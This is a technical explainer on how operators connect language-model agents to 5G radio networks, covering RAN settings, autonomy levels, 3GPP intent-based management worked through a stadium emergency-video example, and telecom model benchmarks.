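# Controlling mobile networks with AI agents: from an operator's request to live radio settings

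## How a mobile network is configured, and where language models enter

Mobile network operators have begun connecting language models to the systems that run their 5G networks. They want an engineer to be able to describe a result in ordinary words, and software agents to work out which radio settings would produce it and change those settings on live equipment. Operators mostly cannot do this yet. *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) describes an industry in which agents analyse network data, identify faults and recommend actions, while acting without a person remains a longer-term ambition. The good or harm an agent could do to a network depends on what the settings are and how a new value reaches a radio, so this section starts with those.

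### Cells, schedulers and resource blocks

A mobile network has a core, which handles subscribers' identities, their sessions and the link to the internet, and a radio access network (RAN), which consists of the many base stations that phones connect to. A 5G base station is called a gNB. It usually covers several directions, called sectors, and in each sector it transmits on one or more bands of spectrum, called carriers. A cell is the area served by one carrier in one sector. A mast with three sectors and two carriers in each has six cells, and engineers normally configure each cell separately.

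Open RAN, the effort to build radio networks from interchangeable parts, divides the work of a gNB among three units that can sit in different places (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *From Telemetry to Intelligence*). A radio unit at the cell site handles the radio signal and the lowest layer of processing. A distributed unit does the rest of the signal processing and controls access to the radio channel. A central unit manages each phone's connection, including its moves between cells.

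The scheduler is the software in the distributed unit that decides who may use the channel at each moment. It allocates physical resource blocks (PRBs), the smallest pieces of spectrum it can give a user. In the most common configuration, a 100 MHz 5G carrier has 273 PRBs, each 360 kHz wide, and the scheduler can reallocate them every half millisecond. A user's speed depends on how many blocks the phone gets and how much data each block carries. A block carries tens of times more data to a phone with an excellent signal than to one at the limit of coverage.

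### Five settings and what they do to users

Transmit power is the simplest setting. Raising it gives people indoors and at the edge of the cell a stronger signal, and each increase of 3 decibels doubles the power. The signal also spills into neighbouring cells, where it interferes with other people's connections and slows them down. Lowering the power saves electricity but may leave gaps in coverage.

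Antenna tilt is the angle at which the antenna points below the horizon. Tilting it down concentrates the signal near the mast and reduces interference with neighbouring cells, but weakens the signal for users further out. Tilting it up does the reverse. Engineers or software can change the tilt of most modern antennas remotely. T-Mobile's technology chief, John Saw, said that the company's autonomous network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a winter storm in January 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*.

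Handover thresholds govern when a phone moves from one cell to another. A phone usually reports a neighbouring cell once that cell's signal has been stronger than the current cell's by a set margin for a set time (say, 3 decibels for a third of a second). The gNB then orders the move. If the margin is too small, phones bounce back and forth between cells, with a short interruption each time, and if it is too large, a phone stays on a fading cell until the call drops. Engineers also adjust the margin to move users from a crowded cell to an emptier one.

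Scheduler weights decide who goes first when there is a queue. Many schedulers use some version of proportional fairness. For each user the scheduler computes

priority = weight × (data rate the user could get now ÷ average rate the user has had lately)

and serves whoever scores highest. Suppose that ten users in similar radio conditions all have data waiting. With equal weights each gets about a tenth of the cell. Raise one user's weight to 5 and that user gets about 5/14 of it, or 36%, while each of the other nine falls from 10% to about 7%.

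A slice share does something similar for a whole class of traffic. A slice is a logical part of the network with its own service requirements and share of resources, and an operator can guarantee it a minimum portion of a cell's blocks. On the carrier above, a minimum of 30% is about 82 blocks. The operator can let other users borrow those blocks when the slice is idle. If it reserves them outright, they stay empty even when other users need them.

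In a crowded cell there are no spare blocks, so changing weights and shares only moves capacity from some people to others. The settings also interact, so changing one is rarely enough to meet even a request that sounds simple. *AgentRAN* (Elkael, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an operator that wants emergency sensors to take precedence over ordinary broadband. According to the paper, engineers today must adjust scheduling weights, power targets and resource allocation by hand, across potentially dozens of parameters and pieces of equipment.

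### From the operations centre to the radio

The running example is an operator's request, on the day of a match, to give emergency video priority in the stadium cells until the event ends. In this example, emergency video already has its own slice, and the setting to change is that slice's minimum share of blocks in those cells, which must rise from 10% to 30%.

The O-RAN Alliance is the industry body that writes the Open RAN specifications. In its architecture, the change begins in the management layer, formally called Service Management and Orchestration. This layer holds every cell's configuration and performance history. The history consists mostly of key performance indicators (KPIs), which are measurements such as throughput, delay or the share of call set-ups that fail. The management layer also contains the slower half of the RAN intelligent controller (RIC), a platform for control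 applications. This half, the non-real-time RIC, hosts applications called rApps, whose control loops take longer than 1 second and in practice often run over minutes or hours. An rApp can use data from the whole network to identify the stadium cells and determine that emergency video needs more capacity.

The management layer can write the new 30% directly into the distributed unit's configuration over the O1 interface, which also carries management data back up. This suits a value that will stay in place for hours. Alternatively, the rApp can send a policy over the A1 interface to the near-real-time RIC, the faster half of the controller. The policy might specify the traffic, the cells and a target for delay, without setting the exact share.

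The near-real-time RIC hosts xApps, which run control loops lasting 10 milliseconds to 1 second. An xApp receives measurements from the base station over the E2 interface, compares them with the policy and sends control messages back over the same interface. If several ambulance crews switch on their cameras at once, the xApp could raise the share above 30% within a second and lower it again afterwards. The scheduler in the distributed unit applies the current share every half-millisecond, and the radio unit transmits the result.

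Neither half of the controller can react within a few milliseconds. For faster control, researchers have proposed dApps, small applications that run on or beside the distributed and central units in loops shorter than 10 milliseconds. Mayhoub and colleagues class them as an emerging extension from the research literature. dApps can also use bulky or private radio data locally, without sending it all to a remote controller.

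Many live networks instead run on management systems that the equipment vendor supplies with the radios, and the connections between the two follow that vendor's own formats. TM Forum is an industry association of operators and their suppliers. Its chief technology officer, George Glass, complained in Morris (2024), *'Vendors who love lock-in' obstruct autonomous networks, says TMF*, that just about everything between the management software and the network was still vendor-specific. Industry sources told Morris that several interfaces between the Open RAN management layer and the rest of the radio network were not open either, so an operator had to buy both from one supplier. Some interfaces may have opened since those remarks were published in June 2024.

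The older systems will remain in use for some time, though. Kailem Anderson of the software vendor Blue Planet says in Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026) that operators "aren't good at ripping and replacing" and instead build on top of what they have. An agent therefore has to write to several vendors' systems, each with its own names for the same setting, and rely on inventories that may hold conflicting records of what equipment exists. Susan White of Netcracker, another software vendor, says in the same article that out-of-date inventories give agents wrong information.

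### Self-organising functions, intents, language models

The automation of radio settings predates language models. From about 2008, 3GPP, the body that writes the mobile standards, specified self-organising network functions for 4G. These let a base station discover its neighbours, adjust handover margins when too many calls dropped, or shift load to a quieter cell. Each function followed a fixed procedure towards a fixed target set by an engineer, who also chose which functions to switch on. TM Forum (2019) adopted the same vocabulary of self-configuring, self-healing and self-optimising infrastructure in its first white paper on autonomous networks.

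In intent-based management, the engineer declares an outcome instead of typing commands, and software converts it into configuration. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) describes this as the "what" against the "how". RCR Wireless traces the idea to the mid-2010s and to dissatisfaction with typed commands, which frequently led to outages. Intent-based management did not replace the earlier self-organising networks. A 3GPP specification, reproduced in iTecSpec's *Concepts and background*, lists both as enablers of an autonomous network.

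An intent in this sense still had to be written in a formal vocabulary that the receiving system could process, and few people outside the engineering team could do that. Language models can act as translators. TM Forum says that networks need a formal way of expressing intents so that machines can exchange them, and that generative AI can turn a customer's plain language into those expressions. Some researchers, including Elkael and colleagues, also let models choose the settings. Operators have adopted generative AI faster than TM Forum expected. In its survey of 125 people at 80 companies, excerpted in *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN*, almost a third said that they had already introduced generative AI into network operations, though most were still planning to. The excerpt does not break that third down by task, and a chatbot that answers engineers' questions would presumably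 count.

Four terms need fixing here, because vendors use them loosely.

An *intent* is a statement of the result an operator wants, without the steps or settings that achieve it. The stadium request is one.

A *policy* is a machine-readable instruction that a person or program derives from an intent, with fields such as traffic class, cells and priority. "Emergency video, these eight cells, highest priority, until 23:00" is close to a policy. Turning the intent into a policy takes several decisions, such as which cells count as the stadium and when the event is over.

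An *agent* is software built on a language model that reads network data, decides and acts through tools, usually in a loop. Elkael and colleagues list perception, memory, reasoning and action as its defining properties. NVIDIA's *How Telcos Build Autonomous Networks with Agentic AI* describes an agent more mechanically, as a control loop that wraps around one or more models, keeps track of the session and picks the tools to call. An agent needs tools because a language model by itself only produces text, which can alter a cell only if another program passes it to an interface such as O1.

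A *large telecom model* is a language model further trained on telecom standards, configurations and network data. An agent may use one of these or a general model.

### The scale of autonomy

The industry mostly uses a six-level scale from TM Forum to describe how much of this work a network does by itself. The scale divides any operational job into five tasks: carrying out actions (execution), noticing what is happening (awareness), analysing why, deciding what to do, and setting the goal (intent). The level depends on whether people or the network do each task.

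| Level | TM Forum's name | What a person still does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Manual operation | All five tasks, with some help from monitoring tools |
| 1 | Assisted operation | Analyses, decides and sets goals; shares execution and awareness with the system |
| 2 | Partial autonomy | Decides and sets goals; shares awareness and analysis |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Sets goals; shares analysis and decisions |
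| 4 | High autonomy | Shares the setting of goals |
| 5 | Full autonomy | None of the five tasks |

3GPP has a parallel table, reproduced in iTecSpec's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*, that divides the work in the same way at least up to level 4. On this scale, the stadium request would count as level 3 if the system proposed the new share and an engineer approved it. It would count as level 4 if the engineer wrote the request and the system did everything else. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* also notes that a person still sets the objective at level 4. Level 4 can include human checks too. In TM Forum's level 4 target for fault management, the system automatically repairs faults that can be fixed remotely, but certain repairs still need manual review.

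Strictly, a level describes a scenario, meaning one kind of operation in one part of the network, such as fault management in the RAN. Levels below 5 apply only to selected scenarios. An operator that announces "level 4" has usually reached it in one or a few scenarios. Gabriele Di Piazza of Blue Planet argues in Fierce Network that automating a single function should not count as level 4.

So where did operators stand in 2026? TM Forum's own answer, in a report of March 2026 that Fierce Network summarises, was that "most operators are between Levels 2 and 3". NVIDIA gives the same range, citing TM Forum's scale. I would not be the first reader to want a number behind that sentence, and

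 the wording turns out to be older than the report: an earlier TM Forum publication, which Nokia hosts, contains the same sentence. The survey figure is more informative. Some 21% of respondents placed their company at level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year before, which leaves nearly four in five below level 3.

Other counts are lower. GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the operators' trade association, found that more than two thirds of operators were at level 2 or below, according to TelecomLead's *GSMA Intelligence*. Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* places most operators at levels 1 to 2 across their whole networks. Accenture's estimate is the lowest, with roughly 79% at level 0 or 1, based on a survey of "a few hundred" executives reported in Fierce Network's *Accenture*. In IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks*, 6% of operators reported level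 4. All of these figures rest largely on what companies say about themselves, and each survey covers different companies. It seems safe to say that the typical operator was below level 3, but anything more precise would be a guess.

Even so, TM Forum's count of level 4 certificates for single scenarios rose within a year from 15 at six operators to 53 at 20, with 87% of them in Asia, according to TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026). TM Forum has found its assessment tool too subjective, according to Fierce Network, and is working on improvements. As one improvement, TM Forum and a Chinese research academy released a test in November 2026 that uses data from the live network. China Unicom scored 3.8 on it, according to PR Newswire's *China Unicom Completes the World's First Standardized Live-Network Assessment of Autonomous Networks* (2026). The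 test covers faults in the core network, not radio settings.

Network change management, which covers adjustments to equipment and configuration from start to finish, is the most relevant category for an agent that changes settings. It averaged 1.9 in Bain's analysis of self-assessments by 45 operators, compared with 2.7 for fault management. Bain says operators struggle most in this area, and blames old support systems that span several vendors and data that isn't shared between departments. Changing a slice's share for one evening is an adjustment of this kind, although an operator might also classify it as network optimisation, which averaged 3.9 on a small sample.

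## Writing the operator's goal so that a machine can check it

An engineer who knows the site will understand the request "give emergency video priority in the stadium cells until the event ends", but a program can't check whether the network has met it, because it gives no measurable target or exact end time. A person or a language model has to turn the request into a record with fields. Ordinary software can then use those fields to check whether the cells exist, whether they have enough capacity, and whether that capacity is already reserved for an earlier request.

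3GPP started work on such a record in June 2018 and published its specification, TS 28.312, four years later (3GPP, 2024). ETSI, the European standards body, republishes 3GPP's texts, and its April 2026 version is *Management and orchestration; Intent driven management services for mobile networks* (2026). The specification requires an intent to be measurable from network data, and the stadium request as currently worded is not.

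### What an intent contains

An intent holds one or more expectations. Each expectation has an object, which is what the operator cares about (such as a slice, a radio service or the radio network in some area), and a list of targets for that object. A target consists of a name, a comparison and a value, as in "uplink throughput per user, at least, 5 Mbit/s". Uplink is the direction from the phone or camera to the network. An expectation can also have contexts, which are conditions under which the targets apply, such as a group of users, a time window or a level of load.

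A context has the same three parts as a target, so the two are easy to confuse. In ETSI's example, an operator wants fewer than 2% of radio links to fail whenever the load is above 50%. If both numbers are entered as targets, the system may try to keep the load above 50%. Language models fill in such fields with varying accuracy, and checking only the format would not catch this error.

### Who sends what

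In the specification, the consumer is the party that states the intent, and the producer is the system that fulfils it. The producer is so called because it produces a management service that the consumer uses. In the stadium case, the consumer is the operator's operations team, or an agent working for it, and the producer is the radio management system. These roles can form a chain. For example, a police force might state an intent to the operator, which then writes a narrower one for its own radio management system.

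3GPP stores the intent as a managed object and creates, reads, changes and deletes it with the same messages it uses for other managed objects.

| Step | Who acts | Message | State of the intent afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Create | Consumer sends the intent, producer stores it | createMOI | Acknowledged |
| Check feasibility | Producer checks, then reports to the consumer | Feasibility report | Compliant, or fulfilment failed |
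| Suspend, activate | Consumer asks, producer changes the state | modifyMOIAttributes | Suspended, then compliant again |
| Report fulfilment | Producer notifies the consumer, or the consumer queries | notifyMOIAttributeValueChanges or getMOIAttributes | Fulfilled, or degraded if a target later slips |
| Modify | Consumer asks, producer updates the intent | modifyMOIAttributes | Acknowledged |
| Delete | Consumer asks, producer removes the intent | deleteMOI | Terminated |

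A new intent is active as soon as the producer creates it, and "activating" an intent only lifts a suspension. An operator who wants a person to review an intent before it takes effect should therefore first create it with its purpose set to "feasibility check". The producer then evaluates the intent without changing the network, and the consumer submits it for fulfilment after the review.

Modifying an intent returns it to the acknowledged state. If the match runs into extra time and someone moves the end from 23:00 to 23:30, the intent can then fail a new feasibility check while the cameras are running. An intent whose fulfilment has failed stays failed until the consumer modifies or deletes it, even if the radio conditions that caused the failure have improved.

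Deleting the intent is also not the same as restoring the old settings. The state table covers the intent's status but not the slice share that the system raised to meet the intent.

### TMF921 and the A1 policy

TM Forum has its own interface for the same purpose. In the *TMF921 Intent Management API User Guide v5.0.0* (2024), which is still marked as a beta, an intent owner sets the intent, an intent handler reports on it, and the two can negotiate. Owner and handler correspond to 3GPP's consumer and producer. Ericsson's *Intent in Modeling and Interface* (2022) lists only three mandatory operations: set, remove and report. TM Forum's *IG1253C Intent Life Cycle Management and Interface v1.1.0* makes negotiation optional and notes that it requires software that can predict results.

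The larger difference is in vocabulary. TM Forum's *Intent Common Model* is deliberately not tied to any domain, whereas 3GPP's TS 28.312 has ready-made fields for cells, radio throughput and PRB load. The two can be used in sequence. *Intent Driven Management* (Xu, Scott and Mwanje, 2023) reports that a 3GPP study drew up guidelines for translating a customer's request in TM Forum's format into a 3GPP intent from the service provider to the network operator.

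Only the A1 policy reaches a radio controller in a form that an xApp there can act on. For an intent under TS 28.312, an "intent handling function" in the management system must first turn it into policies or settings. 3GPP deliberately leaves the internals of this function unstandardised, and most of the agent systems in the research literature would sit inside it.

The word "policy" has different meanings in these documents. For Xu and colleagues, a policy specifies an action and the conditions for taking it, for instance "if average throughput falls below this threshold, do the following". An A1 policy can specify only a target for delay and leave the action to the xApp, which makes it closer to a small intent in their terms.

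### The stadium request, field by field

The fields below come from TS 28.312, and the values are invented. The specification's radio service expectation type suits the cameras. Protecting everyone else requires a second expectation in the same intent, of the radio network type.

| What the operator must decide | Field | Value for the stadium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic class | Service type and user group | Emergency video, identified by its slice |
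| Cells | Cell context | Eight cells, by identifier |
| Target | Uplink throughput per user; number of users | At least 5 Mbit/s each, for 12 cameras |
| Start and end | Scheduling time context | 17:00 to 23:00 on match day |
| Limit on harm to others | Second expectation: share of cells with low uplink throughput, for ordinary broadband users | Less than 10% of the eight cells below an average of 1 Mbit/s per user, same hours |
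| Priority | Intent priority, from 1 (highest) to 100 | 10 |
| Reporting | Observation period | 60 seconds |
| Right to ask | None | Duty manager for public safety, in a separate log |

The limit on harm shows why someone has to read the definitions. ETSI's introduction to this kind of intent describes the target as the percentage of *users* with low throughput, but the field's definition divides the number of *cells* with low throughput by the total number of cells. An operator who had read only the introduction would think that "less than 10%" meant fewer than one user in ten would have low throughput. With eight cells, a single bad one makes 12.5%, so the limit means that no cell may fall below the threshold. A cell also passes as long as its average throughput is high enough, even if some users in it have very low throughput.

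The specification refers repeatedly to an "authorized" consumer, but an intent has no dedicated attribute for who the consumer is or who authorized the request. The operator has to settle this outside the intent, before the producer receives it.

Blank fields are dangerous too, because the specification fills many of them with defaults. A missing priority becomes 1, the highest. A missing purpose becomes "fulfilment without negotiation", so the producer goes ahead. In the generic model, a missing comparison becomes "is equal to", so a camera sending 6 Mbit/s would miss a target of 5 Mbit/s. Each expectation and target also has a preference weight that defaults to 0, which marks it as optional. A half-finished intent could therefore start at once, outrank everything else from the same team, and contain no compulsory requirements. It seems wise to reject any intent that leaves these fields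 blank, even if the standard allows it.

### What the request leaves out

Many details in the table are missing or ambiguous in the original sentence, so somebody had to supply them. The sentence does not give the number of cameras, their data rate or the direction of the traffic. "Video" on a mobile network usually means downlink traffic to people watching it, but these cameras send video on the uplink. "The stadium cells" might or might not include the car park and the railway station, where a crowd emergency could well happen. "Emergency video" might cover police body cameras, ambulance crews and the stadium's own security cameras, or only some of these. The event might end at the final whistle or when the last spectators have left.

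A system that asked about all of this would be so tiresome that operators would stop using it. Some gaps it can close from records: the slice identifier, the cells on the site, the kick-off time. For others a default does little harm, and the observation period is one of those. A question back to the operator is worth the trouble where the records are silent and a different answer would change what happens to people. In this case I count four such questions:

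- How many cameras could be in one cell at the same time, and at what rate?
- How slow may uploads become for everyone else?
- Does the priority stop at 23:00, or when the officer in charge releases it?
- Do the car park and the station count?

The right to ask is different, since the person making the request cannot vouch for it. The system has to look that up.

### Does it fit?

The figures here are invented as well. Suppose that all twelve cameras gather in one cell. At 5 Mbit/s each they need

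12 × 5 = 60 Mbit/s of uplink.

If the cell can carry 150 Mbit/s, the video needs 60 ÷ 150 = 40% of its 273 PRBs, or about 110. If interference in a full stadium cuts the cell to 100 Mbit/s, each PRB carries less, and the same video needs 60% of them, or about 164. Forty cameras would need 200 Mbit/s, which the cell cannot carry in either case. This estimate is rough because it assumes that each camera gets the cell's average rate per PRB. A camera behind a concrete wall would need more PRBs.

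The earlier version of the example raised the slice's minimum share to 30%. That guarantees 45 Mbit/s per cell in good conditions, enough for nine cameras, and 30 Mbit/s in bad ones, enough for six. So 30% is sensible if the crews spread out over the eight cells, but too little if they all run to the same stand. The first question above is about the largest number of cameras in any one cell because that matters more than the total.

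A fixed share and a throughput target differ in who loses out when radio conditions get worse. If the share is fixed at 40% and the capacity of a busy cell drops to 100 Mbit/s, the cameras get 40 Mbit/s between them, about 3.3 Mbit/s each, and everyone else keeps 60% of the blocks. With a target of 5 Mbit/s per camera, the system has to raise the cameras' share to 60%, which keeps the pictures good but cuts everyone else's share to 40%.

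The limit on harm to other phones can conflict with the video requirement. Suppose sixty other phones in the cell are uploading. In good conditions the cameras leave 90 Mbit/s, or 1.5 Mbit/s per phone, which is above the minimum of 1 Mbit/s. In bad conditions they leave 40 Mbit/s, or about 0.67 Mbit/s per phone, so the intent's two expectations can't both be met. ETSI calls this an expectation conflict. The specification lets the producer keep the expectation listed first, which is the most important, and drop the other. If the video comes first, the limit on harm is only a preference. An operator who needs a firm limit has to enforce it with software outside the intent, and should decide beforehand which cameras lose quality first.

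The result also depends on when the producer runs the check. At noon, with the stands empty, it may find 150 Mbit/s and report the intent as feasible, even though only 100 may be available at nine in the evening. The check should use a forecast for the hours in the intent, ideally based on the last time the stadium was full.

The standard gives the consumer little explanation of why the forty-camera request is infeasible. An infeasible result must come with a reason, but the field allows only two values: "invalid intent expression" and "intent conflict". Neither means that the cell is too small. The report can optionally list the targets that failed. An agent that received "invalid intent expression" could waste a lot of time rewording a request that was already well formed.

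A better approach is to ask what the network can do. The specification has a procedure called intent exploration, in which the consumer leaves a value open and the producer works out the best one it can offer, without changing the network. If the operator were willing to give the cameras half of a 150 Mbit/s cell, forty cameras would get a little under 1.9 Mbit/s each. The emergency services would have to judge whether that is good enough to see what is happening in the crowd. The consumer can also attach a utility function, a formula that scores partial success from 0 to 100. Without one, getting eleven good pictures out of twelve counts as "not fulfilled", the same as getting none.

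### Five ways a request can be faulty

A request is *ambiguous* when two competent people would fill in the fields differently. A system can look for ambiguity by generating the intent several times, preferably with different models or prompts, and comparing the results field by field. If one version lists eight cells and another eleven, the system should ask the operator which cells "stadium cells" refers to. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because several models may make the same wrong assumption about which direction the video travels.

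When a request is *incomplete*, language models tend to fill the gap with a plausible value, so the resulting intent looks complete and hides the fault. The system should therefore record next to each field whether its value came from the operator's words, a named record, a default or the model's own guess. If the model guessed a value that affects other users, the system should stop and ask the operator.

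Many impossible requests can be identified by calculating the required share, which comes out above 100%, as it did for the forty cameras. Others are impossible because the management system doesn't support the target. The consumer can check this before sending a request, because each intent handling function publishes a list of the objects and targets it accepts. The list can include ranges of values, but a value within the range may still be infeasible in a particular cell at a particular time.

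*Contradiction with an active intent* is harder to spot from the request alone. Suppose the energy team has an active intent that lets the system switch off one of the stadium's two carriers after 22:00 whenever load is below 50%. The stadium intent runs until 23:00, so the two overlap for an hour. Software can find this overlap by comparing cells and hours, which is a good first signal of a conflict but not proof of one. ETSI defines a conflict as one target getting worse as the system works towards the other. Some conflicts will therefore appear only in operation, when the producer sends a conflict report that identifies the intents involved and may recommend modifying or deleting one.

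Priorities will not necessarily settle the matter. The priority number ranks intents from the same consumer, and the specification leaves the ranking between consumers to whoever builds the system. If the energy team counts as a separate consumer, its 1 and the stadium's 10 are not on the same scale. During negotiation the producer may not even report how one consumer's intent would affect another's, because consumers are not supposed to know of each other's intents. That rule makes sense between rival customers. Inside one operator it hides the information a duty manager needs, and somebody with authority over both teams has to be able to see both intents. (Controllers can also clash over a setting when every intent is sound.)

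The last fault is a request that the system satisfies literally without achieving its purpose. ETSI gives the example of an intent to cut energy use by 20% with no other constraint, which the producer could meet by shrinking coverage or serving fewer people. The specification's remedy is implicit intent, an optional feature that is off by default. When it is on, the producer infers from past intents what else the consumer probably cares about and sends this back for confirmation.

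The stadium intent in the table has this fault too. It sets a target for throughput but none for delay. A camera that sends 10 Mbit/s for thirty seconds and nothing for the next thirty averages 5 Mbit/s over the observation period. The producer could report the intent as fulfilled while the picture in the control room froze for half of every minute. Checking the fields would not reveal the problem, because they are all valid. The operator could detect it by comparing the reported status with a measure that the producer does not compute, and ETSI allows the consumer to reach its own verdict on fulfilment. For the match, the operator could have the control room count the seconds of frozen video.

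## Choosing the model and the control loop it runs in

A language model can turn the stadium sentence into fields, but the operator has to choose which model to use and where to run it. A ten-second delay goes unnoticed in the management layer, but the near-real-time controller allows one second at most. The most accurate model isn't always fast enough for the controller. In the fullest comparison so far, the model that performed best on messy network data usually missed the one-second limit.

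### Four kinds of model

A *general model with retrieved documents* is an ordinary commercial or open model that receives the relevant manuals, records and measurements with each request. NVIDIA's example agent for radio configuration works roughly this way, using Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct with tools for querying a database of past and current KPIs. The agent suggests a value and waits for the user to confirm it. The data came from a single stationary device, 1 to 3 metres from an indoor laboratory base station, so the example provides little evidence of how good the advice would be in a real network.

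One example of a *large telecom model* is ORANSight-2.0, a family of models for Open RAN. Its developers reported that it could beat general models on Open RAN tasks, according to *The LLM as a Network Operator* (Giwa, Adewole and colleagues, 2025). The owner of such a model has to update it as specifications change.

A *small local model* has a few billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and can run on one graphics processor on the operator's own premises. Running it there matters because telemetry, vendor logs and network layouts are sensitive. Gajjar and Shah (2026), in *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN*, accept that this sensitivity rules out commercial hosted models for running a network, and recommend open models that the operator trains further on its own anonymised data.

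A *decision model* chooses from a set of possible answers instead of writing text. A program sends it the request, the network data and a list of questions with their possible answers, such as "Which cluster: stadium, hospital zone, north or south?" The model returns a choice for each question, with a probability. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, TypeSafe announced its first public model of this kind, Jev, on 15 September 2026. The program can act on answers with a high probability and refer the others to a person. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about nine in ten of the answers given at 90% are right. An operator would have to test that on its own requests.

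These categories overlap. For example, Nokia's researchers have released AnyJev, which turns an open language model into a decision model by reading the probability it assigns to each option.

### Training, retrieval and constrained output

Training a finished model further is usually called fine-tuning. Engineers collect examples that each pair a request with the policy an expert would write for it. The model predicts the expert's policy one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After each batch of examples, a training program adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the expert's tokens more likely. The engineers then test the fine-tuned model on requests they left out of the training examples.

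Adjusting every weight is expensive. Gajjar and Shah suggest low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weight matrix W, trains two narrow matrices B and A, and adds their product:

W′ = W + BA

A layer of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they have 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many.

Fine-tuning can teach a model each vendor's name for the same setting and stop it from answering in prose when a program needs a policy. It doesn't provide live data such as a cell's current load, and the model may still invent values. Giwa and colleagues note that training records linking a network's state to an action and its outcome are scarce, proprietary and often noisy, especially for failures. A model trained only on successful changes learns little about what a bad change looks like.

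Retrieval adds relevant information to the prompt without changing the model's weights. A program splits the manuals and standards into passages and computes an embedding for each, which is a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings have similar embeddings. When a request arrives, the program computes its embedding, finds the few passages with the closest embeddings and adds them to the prompt. An ordinary database query fetches live measurements.

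Retrieval helps with missing or outdated knowledge if the program fetches the right version of the right document, but it helps much less with poor reasoning. *6G-Bench* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) reviews a wireless benchmark called LDOT, on which retrieval substantially improved answers to conceptual questions but helped little with network optimisation, where the models mostly failed because of faulty reasoning, not missing facts.

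Adding more text to the prompt can make an agent perform worse. Gajjar and Shah tested an agent that validates Open RAN equipment from its log files. When they put all the logs and measurements directly into the prompt, the agent failed every time. With a general-purpose tool for fetching data, it gave accurate results but used more than 1.6 million tokens. Their telecom-specific tool, which filters and structures the data first, cut token use by about 81% without losing accuracy.

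Schema-constrained output works during generation. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary. The serving software discards the tokens that would make the output invalid under the schema and picks from the rest. If the schema allows only four cluster names, the model can't write any other name, and it also can't leave out a required bracket.

A model with constrained output can still choose the wrong cluster. *Intent Interpretation at RIC Timescales* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a small one on requests that came with tables of 57 cells. Every policy the model wrote was valid, but only 6.7% had every field right.

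A schema can also force the model to guess. If the cluster must be one of four names, the model has to pick one even when the request doesn't make clear which one the operator means. The schema should therefore include an "unspecified" value, so that the missing information stays visible.

### What the telecom benchmarks measure

The early telecom benchmarks were multiple-choice tests. TeleQnA has 10,000 questions drawn from standards, research papers and glossaries. Ferrag and colleagues report that in its first results, GPT-3.5 scored 67% and GPT-4 scored 74%, though GPT-4 scored only 64% on the standards specifications. Supplying relevant text raised scores on standards questions by a relative 22.5%, which brought GPT-3.5 close to GPT-4. ORAN-Bench-13K applied the same format to 116 Open RAN specification documents. Both benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest.

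Ferrag and colleagues tested how well language models make decisions. They defined 30 tasks based on standards work, such as judging whether an intent is feasible, and had language models generate 10,000 hard questions from simulated scenarios. After automatic filtering and expert review, 3,722 remained. The 22 models tested answered between 22% and 82% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, and the leading models reached 87% to 89% on intent and policy questions. Some medium-sized models beat larger ones. On selected tasks, the researchers also counted a question as solved if any of five attempts was right. That measure is of little use for a live network, where nobody has marked which of the five answers is correct.

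6G-Bench is still multiple choice, so the right answer is always among the options. The TeleYAML benchmark from the GSMA, the operators' trade association, is closer to the real job because it gives the model a request in plain words and scores the configuration it writes. The GSMA reported that even the top models scored under 30. The other tests in the GSMA's set cover fault diagnosis (TeleLogs), engineering calculations (TeleMath), the TeleQnA questions, and matching excerpts from 3GPP documents to the working group responsible. A version of Google's Gemma that AT&T had fine-tuned came first in fault diagnosis, which is decent evidence that further training helps with that task.

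The TeleYAML result is old for this field, and newer models may well do better. GSMA (2025) published its write-up in October 2025 and has since launched a third release of the Open Telco AI Leaderboard, according to Middle East AI News' *Open Telco AI Leaderboard Release 3 launched at MWC Barcelona*.

A model can score much higher on tests of telecom knowledge than on tests of applying it. In the *Open Telco Leaderboard Dataset*, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 78.3 on TeleQnA in January 2026, but only 38 on fault diagnosis, 31 on calculations and 25 on classifying the 3GPP excerpts. The last three tests have 100 questions each, and their standard errors of 4 to 5 points are far smaller than the gap.

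Such a gap is likely for two reasons. Exam questions about handover margins have fixed answers, but the right margin for a cell depends on its neighbours and current traffic. A policy also has many fields, and one wrong field can spoil it. If a model gets each of nine fields right 95% of the time, with independent errors, it gets the whole policy right only 0.95⁹ ≈ 63% of the time.

### The RANIntent study

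In a preprint from September 2026, Li and colleagues present RANIntent v1, a benchmark they built to test how well and how quickly models turn requests into A1 policies. They then fed the results into a simulated radio network and sent live policies through real control software. Their opening example is also emergency video at a stadium.

For each case, the researchers first set the correct policy, then had one language model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, write a request that expressed it in a style such as an operations ticket, a chat message or a voice command. Another model, Claude-Opus-5.5, worked out the policy from the request and the network data without seeing the answer. The researchers kept the case only if every field of its policy matched the correct one. Half of the requests come from the operator and half from four tenants, which are customers with their own traffic classes.

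This check keeps bad questions out of the benchmark, but it also removes many of the ambiguous requests that cause trouble in practice, because two models would interpret them differently. The scores therefore show how the models handle clear requests.

There are 300 test requests. Half of them name the cells, as in "the stadium cluster". The other half describe the cells by their condition, such as "the most loaded cells", and the model has to find the right cluster in a table of measurements. Each request comes with 16 versions of the table, covering 3, 7, 21 or 57 cells in four conditions:

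- *Fresh* tables show the current state of the network.
- *Noisy* tables state a margin of error, which is always too small to change the answer.
- *Stale* tables include an extra row for every cell. The instructions say to ignore rows older than 10 seconds and use the newest.
- *Contradictory* tables contain two reports for each cell, and the instructions say that reports over E2 override those over O1.

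In about four-fifths of the stale and contradictory tables, one of the extra rows will lead a model that ignores the reading rule to pick the wrong cluster.

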